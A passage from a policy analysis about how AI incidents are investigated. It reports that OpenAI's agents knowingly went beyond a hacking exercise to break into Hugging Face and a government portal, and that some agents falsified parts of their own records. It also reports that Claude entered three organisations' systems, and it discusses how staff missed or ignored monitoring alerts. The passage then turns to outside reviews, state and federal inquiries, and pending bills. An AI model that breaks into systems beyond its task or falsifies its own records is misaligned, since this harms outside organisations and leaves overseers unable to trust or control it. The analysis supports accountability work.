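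| June 27: the run continues after an alert | On-call staff advised that stopping was not required | Their reasons, their authority, and whether a rule covered the case |
| July 7: the hacking exercises resume | Staff had made repairs on July 5 and 6 | Who approved the restart, and whether they knew what responders had found on June 27 |

A safety investigator would need to establish what jobs the people involved held, what they had been told, and what would have happened to the research schedule if they had stopped the run, but it wouldn't need to name them. OpenAI has published nothing comparable to the schedule charts that the Columbia board used, so there is no basis for saying whether schedule pressure played a part in July.

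OpenAI acknowledges that its report concentrates on technical lessons, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that a separate review of its processes is continuing. It also describes two internal bodies that oversee safety, one at board level, and says the repairs have gone through its governance processes. It doesn't say whether either body heard about the June alert at the time.

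One of OpenAI's claims shows why the missing decisions matter. OpenAI says its current monitoring, if it had been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the page would have prevented the breach only if the team had then stopped the agents. On June 27 an alert reached staff, who understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. The new rule on pausing addresses this problem, if people follow it under pressure.

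In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI also did not publish any code or the instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face included code and evidence from its own systems in its July account.

### An outside review on the company's terms

OpenAI also invited an outside review, published the same day. The reviewers were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were unusually open about the review's terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

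On July 29, the reviewers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether the models had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the review period, June 26 to July 13, though almost all the records the reviewers examined came from July 7 or later.

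The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

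The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned remedies. It also excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which agents extended after July 13 and which triggered the alert on July 19. The decisions of June 27 and July 7 fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions was about decisions by OpenAI's staff. The review therefore examined the technical cause, in particular the agents' behaviour, and left nearly all the systemic causes to the company.

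#### Evidence that the company selected

On their first visit, the reviewers began with about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI then supplied about 200 more. The reviewers suspected that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI's check later indicated that the selection contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI selected a much larger set using a simple search like one the reviewers had proposed. The reviewers then had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

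The extra material changed the findings. Until their last visit, the reviewers did not know that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records, and they could not follow how the largest group projects had developed. If OpenAI had held them to the two days on site originally planned, they would have published a report without confident conclusions, as their first draft acknowledged. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it was not obliged to. A body with compulsory powers could have demanded all the material at the start.

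The message board held about 1.2 million entries, and a single transcript was often as long as many books, so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading and spot-checked what they could of more than a thousand pages of analysis. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made errors that the reviewers took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them but could not rule that out.

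Wijk called the model's analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, and Greenblatt joked that the team had done a "slop-vestigation". But three people could not have examined this much material in six days without AI. More time, more staff, or a model from another developer would have allowed more checking.

#### The defence and the critics

OpenAI and the reviewers both defended the arrangement as a precedent. The reviewers thanked OpenAI for its staff's openness and for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during its own investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company would use the experience to improve how it supports such reviews. The defence has some merit, because no law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, and the reviewers published facts that embarrassed the company. Without the reviewers,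 the public would have had only OpenAI's shorter account of how the agents behaved.

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that did the review, said that it had "only covered a small part of the things that went on here". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify restricted access. She said that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

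METR also depends on good working relationships with developers. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls over drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who doesn't need an invitation would not have to make that trade-off.

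The arrangement roughly reverses the NTSB's party system, because the outsiders contributed the analysis and the company controlled most of the rest.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three smaller incidents after OpenAI's announcement. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, an outside testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment for hacking tests. Claude was supposed to be in a simulation but had real internet access, and it entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic said Claude used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

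The misconfiguration is a clear technical cause. The systemic causes would lie partly in the relationship between the two companies, so an investigator would ask which of them was supposed to check that the environment was sealed, and who was watching the tests. In the case of the Eindhoven car park, nobody had settled who was responsible for the equivalent check.

### The official inquiries

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into the company's security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that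 OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

Bonta has also offered a systemic explanation. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames an "internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI itself had reported those 80 losses of control to his office, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

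The claim about culture may be right, but Bonta seems to have had little inside evidence for it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Chemical Safety Board had far more evidence for its criticism of BP's management.

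California and OpenAI also differ over how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. California says OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told the company. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the discovery to an alert from its monitoring tool on July 19, followed by an exchange with Hugging Face the next day. Complete records of the alerts and messages would probably settle this quickly.

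The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, and marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the investigation also includes METR, since both companies had used it to analyse incidents. If outside reviewers' files can end up in an enforcement case, reviewers may be less willing to help and companies may be less willing to confide in them.

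Infobae also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that logs showed AI systems following the instructions they had received, not acting on their own. At Hugging Face, however, the instructions had told agents to use only one specified weakness in a practice target, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. Ferguson may have been referring to other incidents. A safety investigator would normally collect the evidence before announcing a conclusion like his.

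Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions in September and asked for internal policies. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he called it "reckless" not to have taken stronger action once staff knew the agents had gone astray. His questions came closest to addressing the decision of June 27. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, are also seeking information from OpenAI, according to *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* (Singh).

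The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, saying that the requests cover "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". KultureGeek reports that the Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments.

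It is unclear how far the Commission's authority extends, because the incidents happened during internal tests and the EU's AI Act exempts some research. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, which the Act covers.

| Inquiry | Purpose | Power | Latest state |
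|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Establish whether OpenAI broke state law on unfair competition and public nuisance | Subpoenas; a court can order changes, penalties and the surrender of profits | Lawsuit filed November 16; no ruling yet |
| Federal Trade Commission | Establish whether AI companies broke consumer protection law | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony, and possible litigation | No case against either company as of early November, according to Infobae |
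| Senate subcommittee | Find out how OpenAI handled the incident | A letter, which only a subpoena could make compulsory | Answers were due on October 1 |
| European Commission | Establish whether the companies met their duties under the AI Act | Requests for information; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Assessing replies received on November 24; Bloomberg expects formal proceedings in December or January |

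### Why enforcement may never explain the causes

An enforcement agency has to prove a violation, which it can often do without finding out why it happened. California's phrase "ignored or missed", for example, leaves open whether OpenAI's staff saw the signs. An investigator would look at incentives and deadlines if staff ignored the signs, or at how warnings moved through the company if they missed them, and the remedies would differ. The state may be able to win either way, since its nuisance claim rests largely on the argument that the danger of unsafe testing to the public outweighed its benefit.

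The threat of penalties also discourages candour, as it does after a plane crash. OpenAI's staff spoke at length to the METR and Redwood reviewers, who could not punish anyone, but the company gave California very little. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, worked on the incident as an expert retained to assist its outside lawyers. American law often protects such work from disclosure, so investigators may not be able to obtain it.

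Many cases also end in a settlement, which typically requires payments or promises but no account of what happened. The Surfside settlement, for example, left the claims about ignored warnings untested. An agency that closes an investigation without bringing a case may publish nothing. The Commission would have to give reasons for a formal decision against either company, but those reasons would concern duties in the AI Act and might not cover who approved a restart on July 7.

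Enforcement has a clear advantage over a safety investigation because a court or regulator can order a company to change. California's lawsuit could also uncover evidence the reviewers didn't see. If it goes to trial, the state can demand internal messages and question decision-makers under oath, and some of that evidence would become public. But OpenAI could avoid a trial by settling, and even a full trial would produce a judgment only on OpenAI's liability. Other developers run similar tests, and nobody involved in the case would be responsible for telling them what to change. Bills for a federal AI investigator are meant to fill this gap, among others.

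## What would current law and pending bills let an AI investigator do?

Current laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to report certain incidents, and do not assign anyone to find out why an incident happened. The European Union comes closest, because the European Commission can demand documents and test a model. In the US Congress, two bills would each create an investigation board, and several others would add reporting duties.

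### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers *frontier models*, the most advanced AI models, which the law identifies by the computing power used to train them. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

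As enacted, SB 53 treats an event as critical if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) count only if someone dies or is injured.

Incidents during a developer's internal use of a model count as reportable under SB 53, but the injury condition excludes much of what went wrong in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the law didn't require a report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, but SB 53 doesn't let it demand further records, question staff or inspect systems. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and has general subpoena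 powers to establish whether a company broke the law.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines ranging from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a failure can count even without an attack. However, the Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market, so it is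 unclear whether developers must report an agent that escapes from such a test and reaches real servers.

Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents and information, appoint independent experts, and require access to a model, including its source code. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with a developer about internal testing and safeguards. Neither article mentions compulsory interviews with employees. The Commission uses these powers to check compliance and assess risks, so it can stop once it knows whether the company met its duties, even if it hasn't found out why staff acted as they did.

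### Reporting is not investigating

A developer with a duty to report decides whether an event meets the definition of a reportable event and writes the account itself. It can't report an event it hasn't noticed. An investigator with compulsory powers can choose the questions, demand records that the developer left out, and compare what different employees remember.

A breach in Australia shows the difference between a reporting deadline and an investigation. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company didn't notify him until September 10, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox. A strict deadline could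 have removed the delay between August and September, but not the two months before, when OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. An investigator would ask why the company's monitoring took so long to reveal the breach.

Other existing powers can compel answers, but for different purposes. Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses. After the summer's hacks, House Democrats asked for technology executives to testify under oath, according to Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*. But a chief executive is unlikely to know why the staff on call let a test continue one night in June. Prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. However, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers were still debating whether that law, consumer protection rules or new legislation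 should hold developers responsible for what their agents do.

### Bills that would add reporting duties

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the pending bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely resembles California's, but without the condition that someone must die or be injured. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, although the bill's definitions don't explain the term. The bill excludes deceptive behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but not loss of control during a test, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted.

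The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident to the Department of Commerce, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that the incident has occurred. The developer therefore couldn't wait to complete an internal inquiry. The report would give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the department requires by regulation. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to review every report. From 2028, Congress would receive an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined.

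Two narrower bills cover incident reporting and shutdowns. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require the Commerce Department to identify models capable enough to pose significant risks. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system.

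The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill applies only to systems offered to third parties. The break-in began during a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Developers run such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so an exception makes sense when the model misbehaves inside a sealed environment, but much less sense once it has entered someone else's computers.

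| Bill | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control, access to or theft of weights, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception of the developer; internal use included | Commerce | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, evidence of listed dangerous capabilities | Commerce | 7 days |
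| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to third parties | Homeland Security | 15 days |

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records of incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Investigators would need the version of the model that was running, its instructions, the logs of what it did, and the alerts that staff received. But if the duty to preserve records applies only to incidents as the bill defines them, a developer could delete the records of a model's escape from a test.

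#### The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

In addition to reporting, the FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safeguards at least every six months. The requirement would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. There are roughly five, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill.

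The developer would have to give a verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The verifier would examine governance and risk monitoring as well as the technology. After a critical safety incident, the under secretary could order a special assessment. In principle, an outsider could investigate who received an alert and who had the authority to stop a test.

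Such an assessment would still differ from a safety investigation. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and it could do that by examining the new ones without finding out why the old ones failed. It could also refer violations to the attorney general, so employees would have less reason to speak freely. The duty to publish covers the regular reports and doesn't clearly extend to a special one.

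The verifier could also be assessing its own mistakes, since an honest account of an incident might have to criticise its earlier approval of the safeguards that failed. The bill makes this conflict of interest worse by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified are inadequately protected. The verifier can keep its licence if it shows that it had identified the deficiency and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This exception rewards careful work before an incident, but afterwards it gives the verifier a strong reason to argue that the developer ignored its advice. Commerce would have a similar conflict, since it would have licensed the verifier.

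The bill could also affect the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary Trahan released on November 19, the bill would instead keep state laws that give more protection than the federal one. Her office had not published revised bill text with that change.

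### Senator Markey's independent board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. He argued that the public was learning about AI-enabled attacks "piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. His proposed board would closely resemble the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. According to Johnson, the board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and could subpoena witnesses.

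According to ExecutiveGov, Markey's bill would give the board subpoena power so that it could account for technical, organisational and systemic factors. The board would also examine breakdowns in regulatory oversight and publish its findings and recommendations. This mandate is more explicit than the NTSB's, which lets the members decide whether to examine management and regulators. A company would find it hard to argue that questions about its managers were outside the board's scope.

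The board would also look at near misses, which the bill describes as unauthorised hacks by agents that were "narrowly averted". This could be the bill's most useful provision, because a board that can act only after an attack has succeeded would miss early warnings such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. The bill would set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. But a company might not report a near miss that embarrassed it, so the board would also need to learn of some through mandatory reports or from employees.

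The bill limits which attacks the board would investigate, but accounts of those limits differ. Johnson says the board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face, a private company, might have affected neither. ExecutiveGov says the scope also covers non-federal systems, "particularly" those supporting critical infrastructure, which could include Hugging Face's. The bill's wording matters because a company resisting a subpoena would probably first argue that the incident was outside the board's authority.

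### The ROOT CAUSE Act's board inside CISA

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18, 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The board would identify the root causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would have no regulatory or enforcement power. The magazine's article mentions rules on the board's access to information but doesn't mention subpoenas.

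If the board can't compel answers, it will depend on companies choosing to cooperate. Microsoft cooperated with the former Cyber Safety Review Board, but California says OpenAI has disclosed little even under subpoena. A safety investigator needs some way to respond when a company withholds information, even though companies may well be more open with a board that can't punish them.

"Root causes" could include a developer's management, but the phrase doesn't require the board to examine it. The board could call a badly configured server the root cause and investigate no further. Whether it examined management would depend on its members, as it does at the NTSB, so the rules on membership and conflicts of interest matter more than they would if the mandate named organisational causes.

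The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, although Torres once called for an "automatic process" for investigating cyber events, whether attacks or accidents. He made the proposal to MeriTalk after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in 2024. A vote lets a small board save its staff for the cases that matter most, but it also lets members avoid an awkward case, as the earlier board did when it passed over the SolarWinds intrusion. The bill would require published criteria for choosing cases and regular congressional oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Outsiders could then compare the criteria with the cases the board declined.

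The bill's main weakness is that it places the board inside CISA. Although CISA doesn't regulate AI developers, it has responsibilities that an investigator might need to examine, and two companion bills that House Republicans introduced the same day would add to them. One would have CISA help federal agencies secure their AI agents. The other would write into law the department's lead role in protecting the information technology sector, which it would exercise through CISA. If an agent on a federal network then caused a serious failure, CISA's guidance might be one of the causes, and the board would be investigating its own agency.

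The choice is practical because CISA already knows the companies and receives information about attacks, and a new board could share CISA's offices and technical staff. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), an earlier draft from the Biden administration, also placed a permanent board within the department. An Act of Congress would protect the new board better than a presidential order protected the old one, especially if the Act also fixed the members' terms and gave the board its own budget.

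#### No blame, but perhaps no protection

Neither board would assign legal blame, but that alone gives a witness little protection. The NTSB's statute also bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. Without such a rule, a plaintiff could use the findings of a report that assigned no blame to show that a company had ignored a warning.

Accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, while ExecutiveGov writes that nobody would face liability based on its findings. ExecutiveGov's version is much closer to an inadmissibility rule. It could go too far if a court read it as protecting a company from a lawsuit based on facts that the board found first. The NTSB's arrangement avoids this problem by letting litigants use the investigators' factual reports.

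The protection would matter more if Congress also made developers liable for what their agents do. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy as saying that the heads of AI companies should develop responsibly "or face prison time". A safety investigator's most important question is what the company knew beforehand, and under such a law the answer could also prove an offence. An engineer would therefore have good reason not to answer without knowing who else would see the transcript.

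Congress could pass both kinds of law, as long as the board protected what witnesses told it and prosecutors collected their own evidence. Otherwise, the board could lose its best witnesses because of the liability law.

### Objections to an AI investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI have proposed investigative powers for AI incidents with three limits, each of which answers a common objection. Clear triggers keep the cost down, confidentiality protects secrets, and a single lead agency reduces duplication.

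No board could examine in depth all 80 losses of control that OpenAI alone has reported to California. An AI board the size of the Chemical Safety Board could probably complete a few large investigations a year and would have to rely on short reports for the rest. It would also compete for staff with developers that pay far more. Infosecurity Magazine describes a separate bill under which CISA would recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and research institutions. Some of the board's own recruits would come from the developers under investigation, or hope to work there later, so the board would need to keep them off certain cases.

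With a clear trigger, companies and investigators know in advance which events qualify. But if the trigger is too rigid, a board may have to spend its time on minor incidents that meet the definition. The NTSB has this problem with legally required railway investigations that it has not completed. It might be better to require investigations for a short list of cases, such as an agent entering an outside organisation's systems, and leave the rest to the board's discretion.

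An investigator would see trade secrets and details that could help attackers, such as which behaviour a monitoring system fails to detect. One way of handling this appears in the U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier AI, which would let a developer impose reasonable security rules on its verifier but require the verifier's report to describe any material limit on its access. The public version could leave out certain kinds of information, with an explanation for each omission. Officials who thought a redaction excessive could ask the under secretary to review it against the full text.

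That is considerably stricter than the agreement under which METR and Redwood's researchers examined the Hugging Face incident, which let OpenAI decide what they could publish. But the permitted redactions include a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase a company could use to remove nearly everything about how its monitoring failed. Investigators can usually explain that staff received a warning but had no authority to act on it, and still keep the workings of the warning system confidential. A law could require them to publish at least that much.

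The same loss of control could require reports to Commerce under two of the pending bills, to Homeland Security under a third, and to one or more states and the European Commission. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, and the definitions differ. Staff could be filling in forms when they should be containing an agent. A lead agency could accept one report and pass it to the others. That agency doesn't have to be the investigator, and Commerce would be a poor choice of investigator if it also regulated the developers.

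The industry also has a voluntary reporting scheme, called SAFE, and the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST support another for reporting, collecting and tracking AI flaws. Companies can use these schemes to share minor faults that no law covers, and may share more if they can't be punished for it. But they can also leave out whatever would embarrass them most, so voluntary schemes can't replace an investigation of a serious incident.

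Critics were already questioning the comparison with aviation when President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that Representative Jim Langevin doubted whether the NTSB model would work in cybersecurity, which was largely unregulated. He preferred to combine data from many incidents and use it to guide risk management. Another critic said the timelines alone would make such a body "almost impossible".

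Langevin's point also applies to AI. The NTSB can't impose a rule, but the FAA can, and it has to respond to the NTSB's recommendations. No American agency has comparable authority over AI developers, so an AI board's recommendations would go mostly to the companies themselves and to Congress. A company may act on them anyway, as Microsoft did under unusual pressure, but the board would be more effective if the law also required developers to respond to them within a fixed time and explain any refusal.

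Combined data mainly shows how often something happens, so it can't replace an investigation. A table of 80 losses of control might show that most began during hacking tests. It wouldn't show why staff restarted a particular test, or whether they knew about an earlier warning. Investigators can find that out for a few cases, and the data can then help show whether those cases are typical.

The speed of AI development is a better reason for doubt. A model may be obsolete by the time a one-year investigation ends, which would make technical findings about it less useful. A lesson about who has the authority to stop a test will probably still apply to its successor, though, and a board can publish urgent findings early, as the NTSB does. OpenAI's own technical report took little more than a month, so a preliminary account within a month or two seems realistic if investigators have full access.

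Herr (2024) defended the Cyber Safety Review Board before a Senate committee as an unfinished institution, comparing it to aviation investigation. He pointed out that the first American civil aviation investigators date from the 1920s, but the NTSB emerged in its present form only in the 1970s, after battles over its membership, size and independence. Congress was then considering whether to give the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power, even though some of its members worked full-time for private companies (The Washington Times, 2024). Full-time board members with no such ties would remove much of the difficulty of granting that power.

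### Failures that are not attacks

Both proposed boards grew out of cybersecurity, and their triggers may leave out AI failures that involve no intrusion. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent permission to edit patient records, and the agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes thousands of them. This involves no intrusion because the agent used only the access it was given. The triggers may also leave out a model that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, or one that quietly produces misleading safety research for its developer. Each of these failures could have the same causes as a hack, such as poor testing or an ignored warning.

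The same issue arose in November 2026, when a series of technology failures halted air travel in the US and disrupted Microsoft email and some of JPMorgan Chase's banking services. The homeland security secretary blamed ageing computer systems rather than cyberattacks, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The ROOT CAUSE Act appeared the next day, and *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited these outages as background to it. If "major cyber incident" means an attack, the new board couldn't investigate such failures, although Torres had called for a process covering both attacks and accidents.

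The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem because a loss of control counts whether or not the model attacks anyone. But harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise from a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. If a medical model's bad advice killed 60 patients, the harm would probably not count, because the model would have done none of these things.

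The EU's definition covers such a case, since it includes any death that a model's malfunction causes. But it requires serious harm to have occurred, so it leaves out most near misses. A better trigger for an American board would combine the two approaches, covering serious harm of any kind, any loss of control that reaches outside systems, and near misses that the board considers important. The board would still need to choose its cases carefully, but it wouldn't have to prove that an accident was an attack before investigating it.

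All these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. The table compares the three bills that would let an outsider examine an incident.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major cyber incidents affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, and possibly other systems; near misses | Major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks, after a majority vote | Special assessment at the under secretary's discretion, including after a critical safety incident |
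| Home | Independent board that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Board inside CISA | Private verifier licensed by Commerce |
| Appointment | President and Senate; five members, at most three from one party | Under the bill's rules on membership and conflicts of interest | The developer hires the verifier |
| Compulsory powers | Subpoenas for evidence and witnesses | Rules on access to information; no enforcement power | Access to records, staff and systems, with fines for refusal |
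| Organisational causes in the mandate | Organisational and systemic factors, and failures of regulatory oversight | "Root causes" | Governance and risk monitoring, judged for adequacy |
| Inadmissibility rule | The board assigns no fault or liability | Reviews assign no civil or criminal liability | None in the verification rules; the verifier may refer violations for enforcement |
| Publication | Public findings and recommendations | Published criteria for choosing cases; oversight by Congress | Redacted versions of regular reports; unclear for special assessments |

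## Could an AI investigator reach a developer's monitoring and oversight?

To find out why a developer failed to stop its AI agents, an investigator has to learn how the company records and reviews what the agents do, who receives the warnings, and who may pause or resume the work. Most of the evidence is ordinary company material, such as alerts, messages, staff rotas and approvals. An investigator with the power to demand documents and question staff could understand much of it without first explaining the model's behaviour. But the developer has to have made and kept these records, usually before anyone expected an inquiry.

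Public information rarely reveals enough about a developer's monitoring and oversight. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which is built mostly from news reports. The database's editors also collect responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since they began doing so have one. Richards and colleagues describe the Uber crash in Tempe as unusual because official investigators had published significant details of how the system worked. Another researcher used the investigators' reports and other public ones to identify 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural.

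### Keeping the evidence

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records an investigator would need and why. They treat an incident as the end of a chain with three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
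- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

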